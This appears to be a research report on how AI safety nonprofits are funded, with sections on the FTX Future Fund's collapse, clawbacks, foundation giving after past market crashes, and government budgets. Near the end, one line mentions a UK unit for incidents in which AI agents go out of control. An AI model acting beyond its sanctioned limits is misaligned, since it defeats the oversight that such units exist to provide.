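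Safety groups take different approaches to money from AI companies and their staff. METR takes no money from AI companies, their executives or "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions", and says that in practice it has been stricter still. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. In March 2026 the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on gifts from those companies' staff. Groups with stricter rules lose less when AI shares fall but have to work harder to raise money when those shares rise.

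One critic within effective altruism compared the arrangement with drug companies paying for doctors' training, where the content drifts towards the sponsor's products without anyone lying. The critic offered testable predictions. If the worry is right, within five years Anthropic shares should supply more than 40 per cent of the money for AI safety nonprofits, and groups that recommend binding limits on AI companies should grow more slowly than the rest. METR should also grow more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless it finds government or other outside money. But staff at Anthropic disagree with one another about safety, and some may fund its critics. A slow year at METR could also have many other causes.

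Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, defended charitable funding of this work in an interview that Smith published on 3 September, a month before the sell-off began. He said that groups like Redwood clearly would not exist without donors. He argued that governments move too slowly to build such expertise in time, and that their own AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff. He said of the companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves", and that people trained with charitable money could later work for regulators.

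Berger also rejected the idea that Coefficient was the "Anthropic Foundation", and said he had "basically no idea" how much money it would eventually handle because Anthropic's donors are separate individuals. He estimated that $40 billion a year in new giving would be less than a tenth of American philanthropy.

Berger's case for donors over companies is strong, because a company can end a contract with a tester whose findings it dislikes, while a donor with no stake in the company has no similar reason to withdraw funding. The case is much weaker for donors whose wealth is in that company's shares, and it leaves open who would pay if those shares collapsed. Berger treats charitable money as a bridge until governments are ready to regulate, but the money could run out before governments can keep the staff to take over the work.

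## The collapse of FTX's funding in 2022

Sam Bankman-Fried, who co-founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019, had set out to make as much money as he could and give it all to charity. Anthropic's founders have since similarly pledged to give away most of their wealth. FTX reached a value of $32 billion, then went bankrupt in November 2022, less than nine months after Bankman-Fried's main fund for AI safety opened. Some grantees never received the money the fund had promised them. Others had to work out whether they could keep grants that might have come from customers' stolen deposits.

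### The Future Fund

At its launch in February 2022, the FTX Future Fund (2022) planned to distribute at least $100 million that year, and possibly up to $1 billion. It supported work on AI, pandemics, economic growth and other subjects that it expected to shape humanity's long-term future. Bankman-Fried provided most of the money, with major contributions from his colleagues Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh. Nick Beckstead, who had managed AI grants at Open Philanthropy, ran the fund.

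The fund's main goal for 2022 was to test ways of giving away large sums quickly. It accepted applications for three weeks, received more than 1,700 and funded 69. It also gave more than 100 people, called regrantors, budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars to spend on projects they knew about. Staff screened each suggestion, mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually decided within 72 hours. The fund based regrantors' pay partly on the volume of their grants, which gave them a reason to recommend more.

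| Route, February to June 2022 | Grants and investments | Total | Number for AI | Sum for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31 million | 60 | $11 million |
| Open call | 69 | $27 million | 15 | $5 million |
| Chosen by staff | 25 | $73 million | 1 | $5 million |
| **Total (rounded)** | **262** | **$132 million** | **76** | **$20 million** |

AI projects received 15 per cent of the fund's money but 29 per cent of its grants. The average AI grant was about $260,000, compared with $600,000 for other grants, so the AI money went largely to individuals and small groups, which rarely have reserves.

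The fund kept giving after June. Its website put the total at $160 million in September, according to The Logic's *U of T prepares to return FTX research grant of nearly US$500K*. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* cites a New York Times report that the fund had earmarked $30 million for AI safety. The extra $10 million may consist of later grants and unpaid promises.

Other donors and universities gave roughly $98 million in 2022. The Future Fund's $30 million would have been just under a quarter of the money for safety research outside the companies in the fund's first year.

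### The bankruptcy and the unpaid grants

In November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported close ties between FTX and Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, but FTX had already spent, invested or given away much of the money. It filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Bankman-Fried is serving a 25-year sentence for fraud.

The Future Fund's team resigned the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, according to Fortune (2022), and wrote that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". Nobody has published the total. Outsiders could not tell from the fund's lists which approved grants it had paid.

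Korbinian Kettnaker was among those still waiting for grant money when FTX failed. He had begun a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October, counting on a Future Fund grant of $158,000 for his fees and living costs. His college gave him until 31 January to find another funder, and he left the next day, as Howcroft (2023) reported in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*.

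Donations from Bankman-Fried's family also stopped. The news organisation ProPublica had received $1.6 million of a three-year, $5 million grant for reporting on pandemics and biosecurity, and it lost the remaining 68 per cent (ProPublica, 2022).

### How clawback works

A bankrupt company's remaining assets go to its creditors, who in FTX's case were mostly customers. The bankruptcy estate, the legal body that collects and distributes those assets, can also recover some of the money the company paid out before it failed. This is called clawback, and it is meant to stop people who were paid shortly before the failure from ending up better off than creditors who are still owed money.

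Payments that a company made in the 90 days before its bankruptcy filing are the easiest to recover, because the estate does not have to prove that anyone intended fraud. For FTX, that period began on 13 August 2022. Most of the fund's first 262 grants were therefore outside it, unless the fund was slow to pay.

American law also lets an estate challenge transfers made in the two years before a filing, a period that covered the Future Fund's whole existence. The estate has to show either that the company meant to cheat its creditors, or that it was insolvent and received too little in return. Gifts are vulnerable on the second ground because the giver gets nothing back. A grantee who had accepted the money in good faith and done the agreed work could argue that the work was a fair exchange, but would need a lawyer to make that argument.

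In a statement on 5 February 2023, the estate's new managers asked recipients of FTX money to return it by the end of the month and warned that they might sue those who refused. The statement did not mention the Future Fund. Two months later Mark Felger, a lawyer whom about a dozen grantees had contacted, told Howcroft that none of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand letter. Their grants ranged from $100,000 to $2 million. He said many of them planned to "sit tight".

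The estate can ask the court to order an uncooperative recipient to hand over records. On 25 October 2023 it asked for a subpoena of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that had received at least $6.5 million from FTX in 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). The payments ran from May to September, and the estate said the Center had rejected its requests for information (PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's Payment to AI Nonprofit*). At least the September payments fell within the 90 days. A subpoena only compels a recipient to provide information, but it is often a step towards a claim.

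The estate can then sue or settle. In September 2023 it sued Bankman-Fried's parents, who had taught at Stanford Law School, alleging that the university had received about $5.5 million from FTX entities. Stanford said the gifts were largely for pandemic prevention and research, and decided to return them (Fortune, 2023). That November, ProPublica agreed with the estate to return its donation.

The estate had until November 2024, two years after the bankruptcy, to file claims. It could have asked the court for more time but apparently did not. A demand letter does not extend the deadline. After it passed, a grantee was generally safe unless the estate had already filed a complaint against it or the two sides had agreed in writing to extend the period. Other countries' laws may allow longer. One grantee in New Zealand expected to wait six years, although he doubted that the estate would pay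 local lawyers to pursue a small grant.

His reasoning probably explains why so few small grantees heard from the estate. Of the 262 grants and investments, 119 were for less than $50,000. The estate would lose money by spending $50,000 on a lawsuit over a $33,000 grant, even if it won. Transformer later wrote that Future Fund grants were clawed back, but the best-documented repayments were voluntary or negotiated.

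### What grantees did

| Recipient | Money | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | At least $6.5 million received | Estate sought its records in October 2023 |
| Stanford University | About $5.5 million received | Decided in September 2023 to return it |
| ProPublica | $1.6 million received of $5 million | Agreed in November 2023 to return it |
| Alignment Research Center | $1.25 million received | Returned it in 2024, less costs |
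| University of Toronto | Nearly $500,000 granted | Prepared to return it |
| Korbinian Kettnaker | $158,000 promised, none received | Left his PhD in February 2023 |
| The blogger Aceso Under Glass | $33,000 received | Spent 80%, planned to give away the rest |

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to keep advanced AI systems honest and under control, decided within weeks that its $1.25 million grant morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors. ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022) calls this a "particularly straightforward decision", because ARC had spent little of the money and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. ARC set the money aside, so it paid for no research, and returned it in 2024 after deducting legal and administrative expenses.

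Groups that had already spent their grants faced a harder choice, since they could repay only by using other donors' gifts. Aceso Under Glass' *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* argues that people should give up money they had neither spent nor earned when the fraud came to light, and counts taxes and the cost of moving home as spent. An acquaintance of the author had quit her job and moved abroad relying on an FTX grant, and then had to pay to move back. A reader replied that charities should be quicker to repay than individuals. A freelancer who works for a year on a grant has given up a year of other paid work, but a charity that spends a gift on its mission has lost nothing by accepting it. This reasoning overlooks charities that hired staff or signed leases because they expected the rest of the money.

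The blogger emailed the estate for months, offering to return about $6,000, and got no reply. She then planned to give the money to Feeding America, a hunger charity, because she did not want to reward the theft by funding causes that FTX favoured. She thought the customers still had a moral claim, even though the estate could pay them about 120 per cent of what they were owed. The estate had valued their cryptocurrency at November 2022 prices, and bitcoin had since risen about sixfold.

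### What replaced the money

Nonlinear, a small organisation that supports AI safety projects, announced emergency funding two days after the bankruptcy. But by early December the EA Infrastructure Fund, another source of small grants, seemed to have paused payments it had already approved, according to a post listed alongside Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*.

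The largest response came from Open Philanthropy, even though its available assets had lost almost half their value during 2022. It invited applications from Future Fund grantees who had not received their money, or who wanted to set it aside to return it, if their work concerned AI risk, biosecurity or the effective altruist community. Open Philanthropy warned that it was raising its standards and would turn down some applicants, possibly many, but said it would consider the value of continuity. The form was short, and applicants attached what they had already sent to the Future Fund.

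According to Open Philanthropy's *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, it planned to protect its core grantees from damaging disruption while it paused most other new commitments, but expected to ask many others to wait for a month or so. New applicants who had nothing to do with FTX therefore also bore some of the burden.

A reader asked Open Philanthropy to guarantee grantees against clawbacks, which might have let them keep working at little expected cost. Open Philanthropy did not expect to offer this. Another reader pointed out that a guarantee can invite lawsuits. An estate has little reason to sue a graduate student who could not pay, unless a large foundation has promised to cover the student's losses.

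Ajeya Cotra, who had only begun making grants that autumn, handled much of the technical work. She spent the winter working full-time on the Future Fund's former grantees and returned to more normal grantmaking in late January 2023. All three people who had run Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety programme, including Beckstead, had left the job in 2021.

Open Philanthropy did not publish a total for its emergency grants. It spent $753,162 helping affected individuals move to other work, and recorded its grants to organisations separately. The $753,162 is more than a third of the total the Future Fund gave in grants under $50,000 up to June, though the people Open Philanthropy helped may have had larger Future Fund grants.

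The Future Fund earmarked $30 million for AI safety in 2022. Open Philanthropy's *New roles on my team* puts the organization's technical AI safety grants at about $25 million in 2022 and a similar sum by mid-October 2023, which would come to roughly $31 million for the full year at the same pace. By this rough estimate, the $6 million increase would fill a fifth of the gap left by the Future Fund.

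Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund also gave about $22 million more in 2023 than its earlier yearly average. That increase brings the replacement to $28 million, or more than nine-tenths of the lost funding.

| Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants | Sum | Increase on 2022 | Increase as a share of FTX's $30 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $25 million | | |
| 2023 (estimate for the full year) | $31 million | $6 million | 20% |
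| 2024 | $40 million | $15 million | 50% |
| 2025 (expected that autumn) | Over $130 million | Over $105 million | Over 350% |

The one-fifth figure is probably too low because it leaves out Open Philanthropy's emergency grants in the last weeks of 2022 and its funding for policy work and training. The nine-tenths figure is probably too high because Tallinn's fund may already have grown in 2022, and not all of its money went to AI safety. About half seems reasonable for the first year. The Future Fund might also have grown. If it had given its stated maximum of $1 billion a year, with the same 15 per cent share going to AI, that would have been $150 million a year, which nobody replaced in 2023.

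The last two figures in the table come from Open Philanthropy (2025), which published them while recruiting more staff. Open Philanthropy's growth more than replaced the lost FTX funding within three years, but it also made safety research more dependent on one couple's fortune.

### The Anthropic stake

FTX's biggest payment to an AI company was the $500 million it invested in Anthropic for a stake of about 7.8 per cent, nearly 17 times what the Future Fund earmarked for AI safety. After FTX failed, the shares belonged to the bankruptcy estate, which reached a compromise with customers who had objected to their sale before a judge approved it in February 2024 (American Bankruptcy Institute). The estate sold the shares in stages that year for about $1.3 billion.

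At Anthropic's later valuations, the same stake would have been worth far more. The last column assumes that the shares Anthropic has since issued to other investors halved FTX's percentage, but the actual reduction might be larger or smaller.

| Anthropic's value | Date | 7.8% | 3.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $380 billion | February 2026 | $30 billion | $15 billion |
| About $1.4 trillion | Offer price, November 2026 | $109 billion | $55 billion |
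| About $2.1 trillion | Close, 4 December 2026 | $164 billion | $82 billion |

Even the lowest of these figures exceeds the $8 billion to $10 billion that FTX stole from its customers. But the estate had to repay people who had already waited more than a year, and nobody could be sure in early 2024 that Anthropic would become so valuable. Keeping the stake would have made the customers investors in a single private company, and many would have wanted their money instead.

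Bankman-Fried's fortune depended on customers' money that he had no right to spend, and the profit on the Anthropic shares went first to the creditors and then to the buyers of the stake. If FTX had been honest and survived, its owners could have given AI safety more than any donor has so far.

### Checking donors and counting pledges

*Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* advised organisations to vet their donors more carefully. Some had tried to vet FTX. A research office at the University of California, Irvine wrote under the Future Fund's launch announcement that it could not confirm the FTX Foundation's charitable status, and staff at Berkeley and Santa Cruz asked for basic details such as its full legal name. FTX also told Aceso Under Glass that she owed no tax on her grants, which she later called the clearest sign that something was wrong.

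Such checks would probably not have uncovered the fraud, in which FTX took its customers' deposits. A foundation can have its papers in order and still be giving away stolen money, and a small charity cannot inspect a private company's accounts. But it can find out which legal entity will pay, where the donor's wealth comes from, and whether the money for the whole grant has already left the donor's company. Those answers would have shown that the Future Fund depended on one exchange.

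Kettnaker and ProPublica lost money they had counted on but not received. A grantee can avoid some of this harm by making only commitments it could meet if the next payment never came. For a PhD student, this might mean asking for the first year's money before enrolling. The blogger could drop her project at once because, as a freelancer, she was used to gaps between clients and kept savings to cover them.

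The way grants were distributed also made dependence on a single source of money harder to see. More than 100 regrantors chose projects independently, and the fund gave Longview Philanthropy $15 million to make its own grants. A group with money from two regrantors and Longview might have thought it had three funders, but all three drew on money from FTX, and the four main donors all worked for its companies.

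### How a fall in share prices would differ

Gifts of legitimately owned shares are fairly safe from clawback, so grantees would not have to set money aside for two years or hire bankruptcy lawyers. Grants from a company carry slightly more risk, because if an AI company gave money away while insolvent and then went bankrupt, its estate could try to recover the gifts without proving fraud. A safety group with a large grant from a struggling start-up therefore has more reason for caution than one with a grant from a foundation.

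An ordinary slump also gives grantees more warning than FTX's collapse did. The Future Fund's grantees lost their funder within days, and those still waiting for their first payment received nothing. Foundations cut grants more slowly, so their grantees often have months or years to find other money.

Lost funding would be harder to replace in an AI downturn than it was after FTX's collapse. In 2022, Open Philanthropy and Tallinn could step in because the fraud had not affected their money, although both had lost wealth when markets fell. A slump in AI shares could leave every large donor poorer at once, just as more groups were asking them for help.

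Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna provide about half of the listed AI safety funding for 2026. If they halved their giving, the field would lose 22 to 28 per cent of that funding, about the same share as it lost when the Future Fund closed. The other listed donors would have to give 41 to 64 per cent more to make up the loss.

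## Foundation giving after the 2000 and 2008 crashes

Unlike FTX, most foundations survive a market crash, and how quickly they cut grants depends largely on how they set their budgets. American foundations went through two crashes in the 2000s, and records of their assets and grants show how much of each loss they passed on to the groups they funded.

### The 5 per cent rule and averaging

The U.S. Code requires private foundations to spend at least 5 per cent of their net assets, excluding property they use directly for charitable work, on grants and other charitable costs each year. The median payout rate was 5.2 per cent in 2012, according to the IRS.

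Foundations can choose their own formula for setting grants budgets as long as they meet the minimum. In a survey by the Foundation Center (now part of Candid), reported in *Foundation Growth and Giving Estimates* (Lawrence and Mukai, 2010), about four in five foundations based their grants budgets mainly on their assets. Half of those used the previous year's value, and more than a quarter, or about a fifth of all foundations, used an average of the previous two to five years.

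The table compares two foundations whose assets fall by half from $10 billion. One spends 5 per cent of its average assets over three years, and the other spends 5 per cent of its latest assets. The table covers both the case where prices stay down and the case where they recover after a year.

| Annual budget | Lasting fall, three-year average | Lasting fall, latest assets | One-year fall, three-year average | One-year fall, latest assets |
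|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| First year after | $417 million | $250 million | $417 million | $250 million |
| Second year | $333 million | $250 million | $417 million | $500 million |
| Third year | $250 million | $250 million | $417 million | $500 million |
| Fourth year | $250 million | $250 million | $500 million | $500 million |

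If prices recover after a year, grantees lose $250 million under either formula, but averaging spreads the loss over three years, which is easier for a research group that pays annual salaries. If prices stay down, the averaging foundation gives $250 million more over the first two years than the other foundation. That money comes out of a fund that has already halved, so the averaging foundation's later budgets will be about $12 million a year lower unless investment returns make up the difference.

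When prices rise, averaging can put a foundation's spending below the legal minimum. If the foundation's assets doubled from $5 billion to $10 billion and stayed there, it would have to spend $500 million the next year, but its formula would give only $333 million. The law lets foundations carry forward credit for spending above the minimum in earlier years, and the foundation could use that credit to fill the gap.

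### What American foundations gave

The figures below for 1999 to 2008 come from Lawrence and Mukai. The later figures come from *U.S. foundation giving steady in 2010* (2011) and two Foundation Center publications, *Foundation Stats Now Available* and *U.S. Foundation Giving Reaches an Estimated $54.7 Billion in 2013* (2014).

| Year | Assets at year end | Giving | Giving as a share of the previous year's assets |
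|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | $448.6 billion | $23.3 billion | |
| 2000 | $486.1 billion | $27.6 billion | 6.2% |
| 2001 | $467.3 billion | $30.5 billion | 6.3% |
| 2002 | $435.2 billion | $30.4 billion | 6.5% |
| 2003 | $476.7 billion | $30.3 billion | 7.0% |
| 2004 | $510.5 billion | $31.8 billion | 6.7% |
| 2007 | $682.2 billion | $44.4 billion | 7.2% |
| 2008 | $565.0 billion | $46.8 billion | 6.9% |
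| 2009 | About $590 billion | About $45.8 billion | 8.1% |
| 2010 | $621.4 billion | $45.7 billion | 7.7% |
| 2011 | $662 billion | $49 billion | 7.9% |
| 2012 | $715 billion | $52 billion | 7.9% |

The national figures for 2009 are derived from a later study of California. Ferris and Harmssen's *California Foundations* (2012) reported that the state's foundations gave $6.0 billion that year, 13.1 per cent of the national total, and held $93.3 billion, 15.8 per cent of all foundation assets. Those shares imply national giving of about $46 billion and assets of about $590 billion. Lawrence and Mukai's first estimate of 2009 giving was lower, at $42.9 billion. The higher figure fits the Foundation Center's *Foundation Giving Held Steady in 2010* (2011), which put 2010 giving at virtually the same level as 2009 and 2.1 per cent below the 2008 record.

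After the 2000 crash, foundation assets fell by 10.5 per cent in two years. Giving fell by 0.7 per cent between 2001 and 2003, a pass-through (the fall in giving divided by the fall in assets) of about 0.06. In 2008 assets fell by 17.2 per cent. Giving then fell in 2009 by 8.4 per cent on the first estimate, a pass-through of 0.49, but by about 2.1 per cent on later figures, a pass-through of 0.12.

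Giving USA, the best-known annual survey of American charity, gets its foundation data from the Foundation Center, so it can't be used to settle the matter independently. *Giving USA 2012* (Giving USA Foundation, 2012) put foundation giving in 2011 at $41.67 billion, about $7 billion below the total in the table, partly because it counts giving by corporate foundations as corporate giving.

### Why the totals understate the cuts

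The national totals include money that arrived after the crashes. Foundations received $39.6 billion in new gifts in 2008. Without those gifts, their assets would have fallen by about 23 per cent instead of 17. The Hewlett Foundation raised its grants by 65 per cent in 2002, during a slump, because it had received $2 billion from its founder's estate, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *No More Wiggle Room*.

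Some of the giving also depends little on investments. Fourteen foundations set up by drug companies gave away medicines worth $3.1 billion in 2008, about 7 per cent of all foundation giving. The Gates Foundation, the largest in the country, increased its grants from $2.8 billion to about $3 billion in 2009 while many others cut theirs.

Following the same foundations removes the effect of newly created foundations, though not of new gifts to existing ones. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Forecast for Major Funds Increased Giving in 2015* tracked 31 large foundations, adjusting for inflation. Their assets fell by 27 per cent in 2008, from $163.8 billion to $120.2 billion. Their grants rose slightly that year to $7.9 billion, then fell to $7.5 billion in 2009 and $7.0 billion in 2010, a drop of 11 per cent from 2008. The pass-through from assets to grants was therefore about 0.43, and it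 took two years to appear.

The recovery was also slow. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundation Assets Reach Highest Level Since Downturn*, assets at 66 foundations were still 16.6 per cent below their 2007 level in 2013, and grants were 6.5 per cent below. The pass-through from assets to grants was therefore 0.39 six years after the peak.

Established large foundations are a better guide than the national total, though individual funders vary widely around their average. In 2010, when total giving was flat, more than 45 per cent of the foundations the Foundation Center surveyed said they had cut their giving.

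Foundations kept the cuts smaller by drawing on their reserves. Nearly two in five told the Foundation Center in 2009 that they were using their endowments to support their grants budgets, and more than two-thirds had reduced administrative costs, in some cases by laying off staff. A foundation that has lost most of its money is much less able to draw on reserves.

### The Packard Foundation

David Packard, co-founder of the computer company Hewlett-Packard, and his wife set up the David and Lucile Packard Foundation in 1964. Before his death in 1996, he encouraged the trustees to keep the company's shares, and they did. The foundation received another $6.2 billion of Hewlett-Packard stock from his estate in 1998. Apart from some property, its only other investment was in Agilent, which Hewlett-Packard had spun off, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cutting Its Losses* (2003).

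The Packard Foundation's assets fell 63 per cent, from $13.1 billion in 1999 to $4.8 billion at the end of 2002, while American foundations as a whole held almost as much in 2002 as in 1999. Packard planned $200 million of new grants for 2003, two-thirds less than its budget before the cuts, so its grants fell by a slightly larger percentage than its assets.

Grantees who already had commitments fared much better. Packard honoured every multi-year grant it had promised, and it expected to pay out 8.6 per cent of its assets in 2003, well above the legal minimum. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundation Assets Sag* gives the figures for earlier payments, and its *100 Largest Foundations by Assets 2002* gives the value of Packard's assets at the end of 2000.

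| Packard Foundation | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets at the start of the year | $9.8 billion | $6.2 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Budget for new grants | $455 million | $229 million | $200 million |
| Payments on new and old grants | $463 million | $406 million (expected) | About $410 million |

Between the starts of 2001 and 2003, assets fell by 51 per cent. The budget for new grants fell by 56 per cent, a pass-through of 1.1, while payments fell by about 11 per cent, a pass-through of 0.2. Anyone who looked only at money leaving the foundation would have thought that it had barely reacted. (Another count puts new grants in 2001 above $650 million, probably because it includes a seven-year, $230 million award to a children's hospital, and on that count the cut was deeper still.)

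Packard made 1,510 grants in 2001 and 874 in 2002. It laid off 60 of its 160 staff, including its director of science, and told many grantees in September 2002 that it would probably not renew their grants. It also set aside at least $20 million to help groups it was dropping.

The trustees mostly protected the founders' own causes, such as the children's hospital and a marine research institute, and cut newer programmes hardest. A programme that helped charities improve their management gave out $43.8 million in 2000 and was then cut to $3 million. One consultant complained that the foundation had spared the family's commitments at the expense of strategic work. Some of the work that lost funding had few other donors. When Packard ended its support for science teaching at tribal colleges, the head of the American Indian College Fund expected the effect to be devastating.

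Some grantees cut spending in advance, including a Washington research centre on government budgets that got 8 per cent of its $7.9 million budget from Packard. Its founder explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Packard's Spending Cuts Cause Budget Woes for a Budget Expert* that the centre had cut several hundred thousand dollars.

In the summer of 2002, after most of the fall, the Packard Foundation's trustees decided to halve its holdings in Hewlett-Packard and Agilent by the end of 2007. According to Lawrence and Mukai's data, Packard lost 29.5 per cent of its assets in 2008, close to the median of 28.4 per cent among the 25 largest foundations. Its giving fell by 1.9 per cent that year. By then it was behaving much more like an ordinary large foundation, but even before the second crash it held only $6.6 billion, half its 1999 peak.

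### Ted Turner

Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, held much of his fortune in AOL Time Warner, formed when the internet company AOL took over a media group. His shares fell from nearly $7.5 billion to about $1.6 billion in a year, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Belt-Tightening at Two Foundations Puts the Squeeze on Charities* (2002). He had promised $1 billion over ten years to the United Nations Foundation and $250 million over five years to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce the danger from nuclear and other weapons.

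Turner's pledges were a modest part of his wealth when he made them. After the fall, the original $1.25 billion equalled nearly four-fifths of the value of his remaining shares, although he had already paid some of it. He kept the pledges but spread the payments over several more years. Paying the Nuclear Threat Initiative over eight years instead of five, for example, would have cut its annual income from him from $50 million to about $31 million.

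His separate family foundation cut its giving faster. It gave nearly $70 million in 2001 and expected to give about half that in 2002, a pass-through of roughly 0.6 within a year. It cut its staff from 19 to six and refused all new requests for 2003, so the pass-through was complete for new organisations.

Some of the same charities had other donors whose money was safer. The Global Fund for Women, which both Packard and Turner supported, learned in the summer of 2002 that the Gates Foundation would double its grant to $1 million over two years. Gates had largely separated its endowment from the stock market. The Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy lost a Turner grant worth less than 2 per cent of its income and carried on because it had about 80 funders. Its president expected young organisations to suffer most because so many foundations had stopped accepting new proposals.

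### Cutting more than the rules require

Averaging should protect grantees for a year or two, but only if managers stick to the formula. Like foundations, universities invest large gifts and spend a fraction each year, usually under a written policy. *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks* (Brown, Dimmock and colleagues, 2014) tested whether American universities followed theirs. In one theory, universities use the policy to keep payouts smooth. In another, they treat the endowment as insurance and draw on it more when other income falls.

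Neither theory fitted the evidence. After losses, universities paid out less than their own policies called for, but after gains they did not pay out more. The economists called this "endowment hoarding". It was strongest where the endowment was close to its value when the university's president took office, which suggests that presidents did not want to leave a smaller fund than they had inherited.

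In the earlier example, the three-year formula gives a budget of $417 million in the first year after the fall. If managers hoarded by paying out 4.5 per cent of the average instead of 5, the budget would be $375 million, and the pass-through would rise from 0.33 to 0.5. Hoarding affected university staff. According to NBER's *The Effect of Endowment Shocks on University Operations* (2010), universities with more money in hedge funds, private equity and other assets that are hard to sell tended to cut more faculty and secretarial jobs in downturns.

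Private foundations have less room to hoard because the law requires them to spend 5 per cent of their assets each year, but those that normally spend more can cut down to that minimum. The Rockefeller Foundation lost 6.7 per cent of its $3.32 billion in 2001 and cut its spending by 18 per cent in 2002, according to The Daily Record (2003). The cut was 2.7 times the percentage loss, even though a third of the foundation's money was in bonds and property. The trustees may also have been responding to earlier losses or expecting new ones, so one year's figures probably exaggerate their reaction.

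Donor-advised funds can also stop making grants after a crash. Lawrence and Mukai noted that some funds at community foundations, which pool gifts from many local donors, had rules against letting their value drop below the original contribution. A fund that received shares at their peak might then be unable to make grants for years. This matters to safety groups that expect money from Anthropic staff, although the risk depends on each fund's terms, and an account that sold the shares immediately would avoid it.

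### Which pattern fits the funders of AI safety

The largest safety donors are more like Packard and Turner than like the average foundation. Their wealth is in a few technology companies and cryptocurrency, so a slump in those assets could cost them far more than the 17 per cent that American foundations lost in 2008. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna are probably better diversified than Packard was in 1999, because Meta shares were only part of their portfolio by 2022. Jaan Tallinn may be less diversified.

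The 5 per cent rule gives their grantees little protection. It applies only to money already in a private foundation, and Moskovitz put the couple's foundation assets at about $3 billion in late 2022. Five per cent of that is $150 million, less than a tenth of the roughly $1.6 billion they seem likely to give through Coefficient in 2026. Their foundation may hold much more now, especially if it received his Anthropic stake, but even with $10 billion it would have to spend only $500 million a year.

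Young foundations with living donors can also receive new gifts in a slump, much as Hewlett did from its founder's estate. But any such gift from Moskovitz and Tuna would come from the same fortune that had just shrunk. New donors could help more. If Anthropic's shares held their value while others fell, as they did in early December 2026, gifts from its staff and founders could hide other donors' cuts in the field's total, as new gifts did in the national figures.

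University presidents hoard partly to preserve an endowment. That reason is weaker for these donors, since Moskovitz and Tuna plan to give nearly everything away and have no permanent fund to protect. The Atlantic Philanthropies, which had recently decided to spend all its money, planned to raise its giving from $333 million to about $400 million a year in 2002, while Packard was cutting. But donors who give during their lifetimes can still cut back, as Turner did when he halved his foundation's grants.

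It is reasonable to expect a large safety donor to have a pass-through of about 0.5 in the first year of a slump, rising towards 1 by the third if prices stay down. The first figure is close to the pass-through for the 31 large foundations after 2008 and for Open Philanthropy in 2022, measured against its plan. The second is based on Packard's new grants. Payments would fall more slowly than approvals, because Coefficient, like Packard, has made multi-year commitments. But a group whose grant expires in 2027 would face a cut in new grants close to Packard's 56 per cent.

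Each donor's priorities would then decide who lost most. AI safety is one of Tallinn's main causes and among the largest at Coefficient, so in a slump both might protect it, as Packard's trustees protected the children's hospital. AI safety is only a small programme at Schmidt Sciences, which could drop it more easily.

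## How much safety funding a downturn would remove

The size of the loss depends on how much each payer spends now, how far its wealth or revenue falls, and how much of that fall it passes on:

safety funding after a downturn = sum over all payers of [present funding × (1 − pass-through × fall in the payer's wealth or revenue)]

A donor who gives $100 million a year, loses 40 per cent of their wealth and has a pass-through of 0.5 would still give $100 million × (1 − 0.5 × 0.4) = $80 million a year. Government spending is the only figure still missing.

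### What governments spend

| Programme | Money | Period |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, existing plan | £60 million (about $80 million) | Each year to March 2030 |
| UK AI Security Institute, addition of October 2026 | £120 million | Unclear |
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million, partly from companies and charities | One pooled fund |
| American centre for AI standards (CAISI, now CAISSI) | Up to $10 million | Each year |
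| AI Forge | About $1.5 million per award | One year |

Britain's AI Security Institute has by far the largest of these budgets. The British science ministry planned £66 million for it in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, to maintain its current operations (DSIT, 2025). At 3 per cent inflation, the last £60 million budget would buy about 8 per cent less than the first. The ministry calls its figures a guide and can move money between years or away from programmes that perform poorly.

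HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) then promised the institute another £120 million on 24 October 2026. If the institute spends this evenly over the three financial years to March 2030, its annual budget will rise to £100 million, or about $133 million. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) reports that the money was part of a package of more than £415 million for AI security, but most of the rest is for biosecurity and defence against hackers. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also lists £40 million for a new unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go out of control, which is closer to policing than research.

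Some of this public work relies on AI companies. A new biosecurity laboratory will get £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. If one of those companies failed, the laboratory would lose some of the promised credits even if the government paid in full.

The Commerce Department's center for testing advanced AI models gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). The department recently renamed it from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The fiscal 2026 law caps its funding at that amount, out of at least $55 million for AI research at its parent agency, according to Federal Budget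 IQ. CAISSI has also stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader, so money may not be its main problem.

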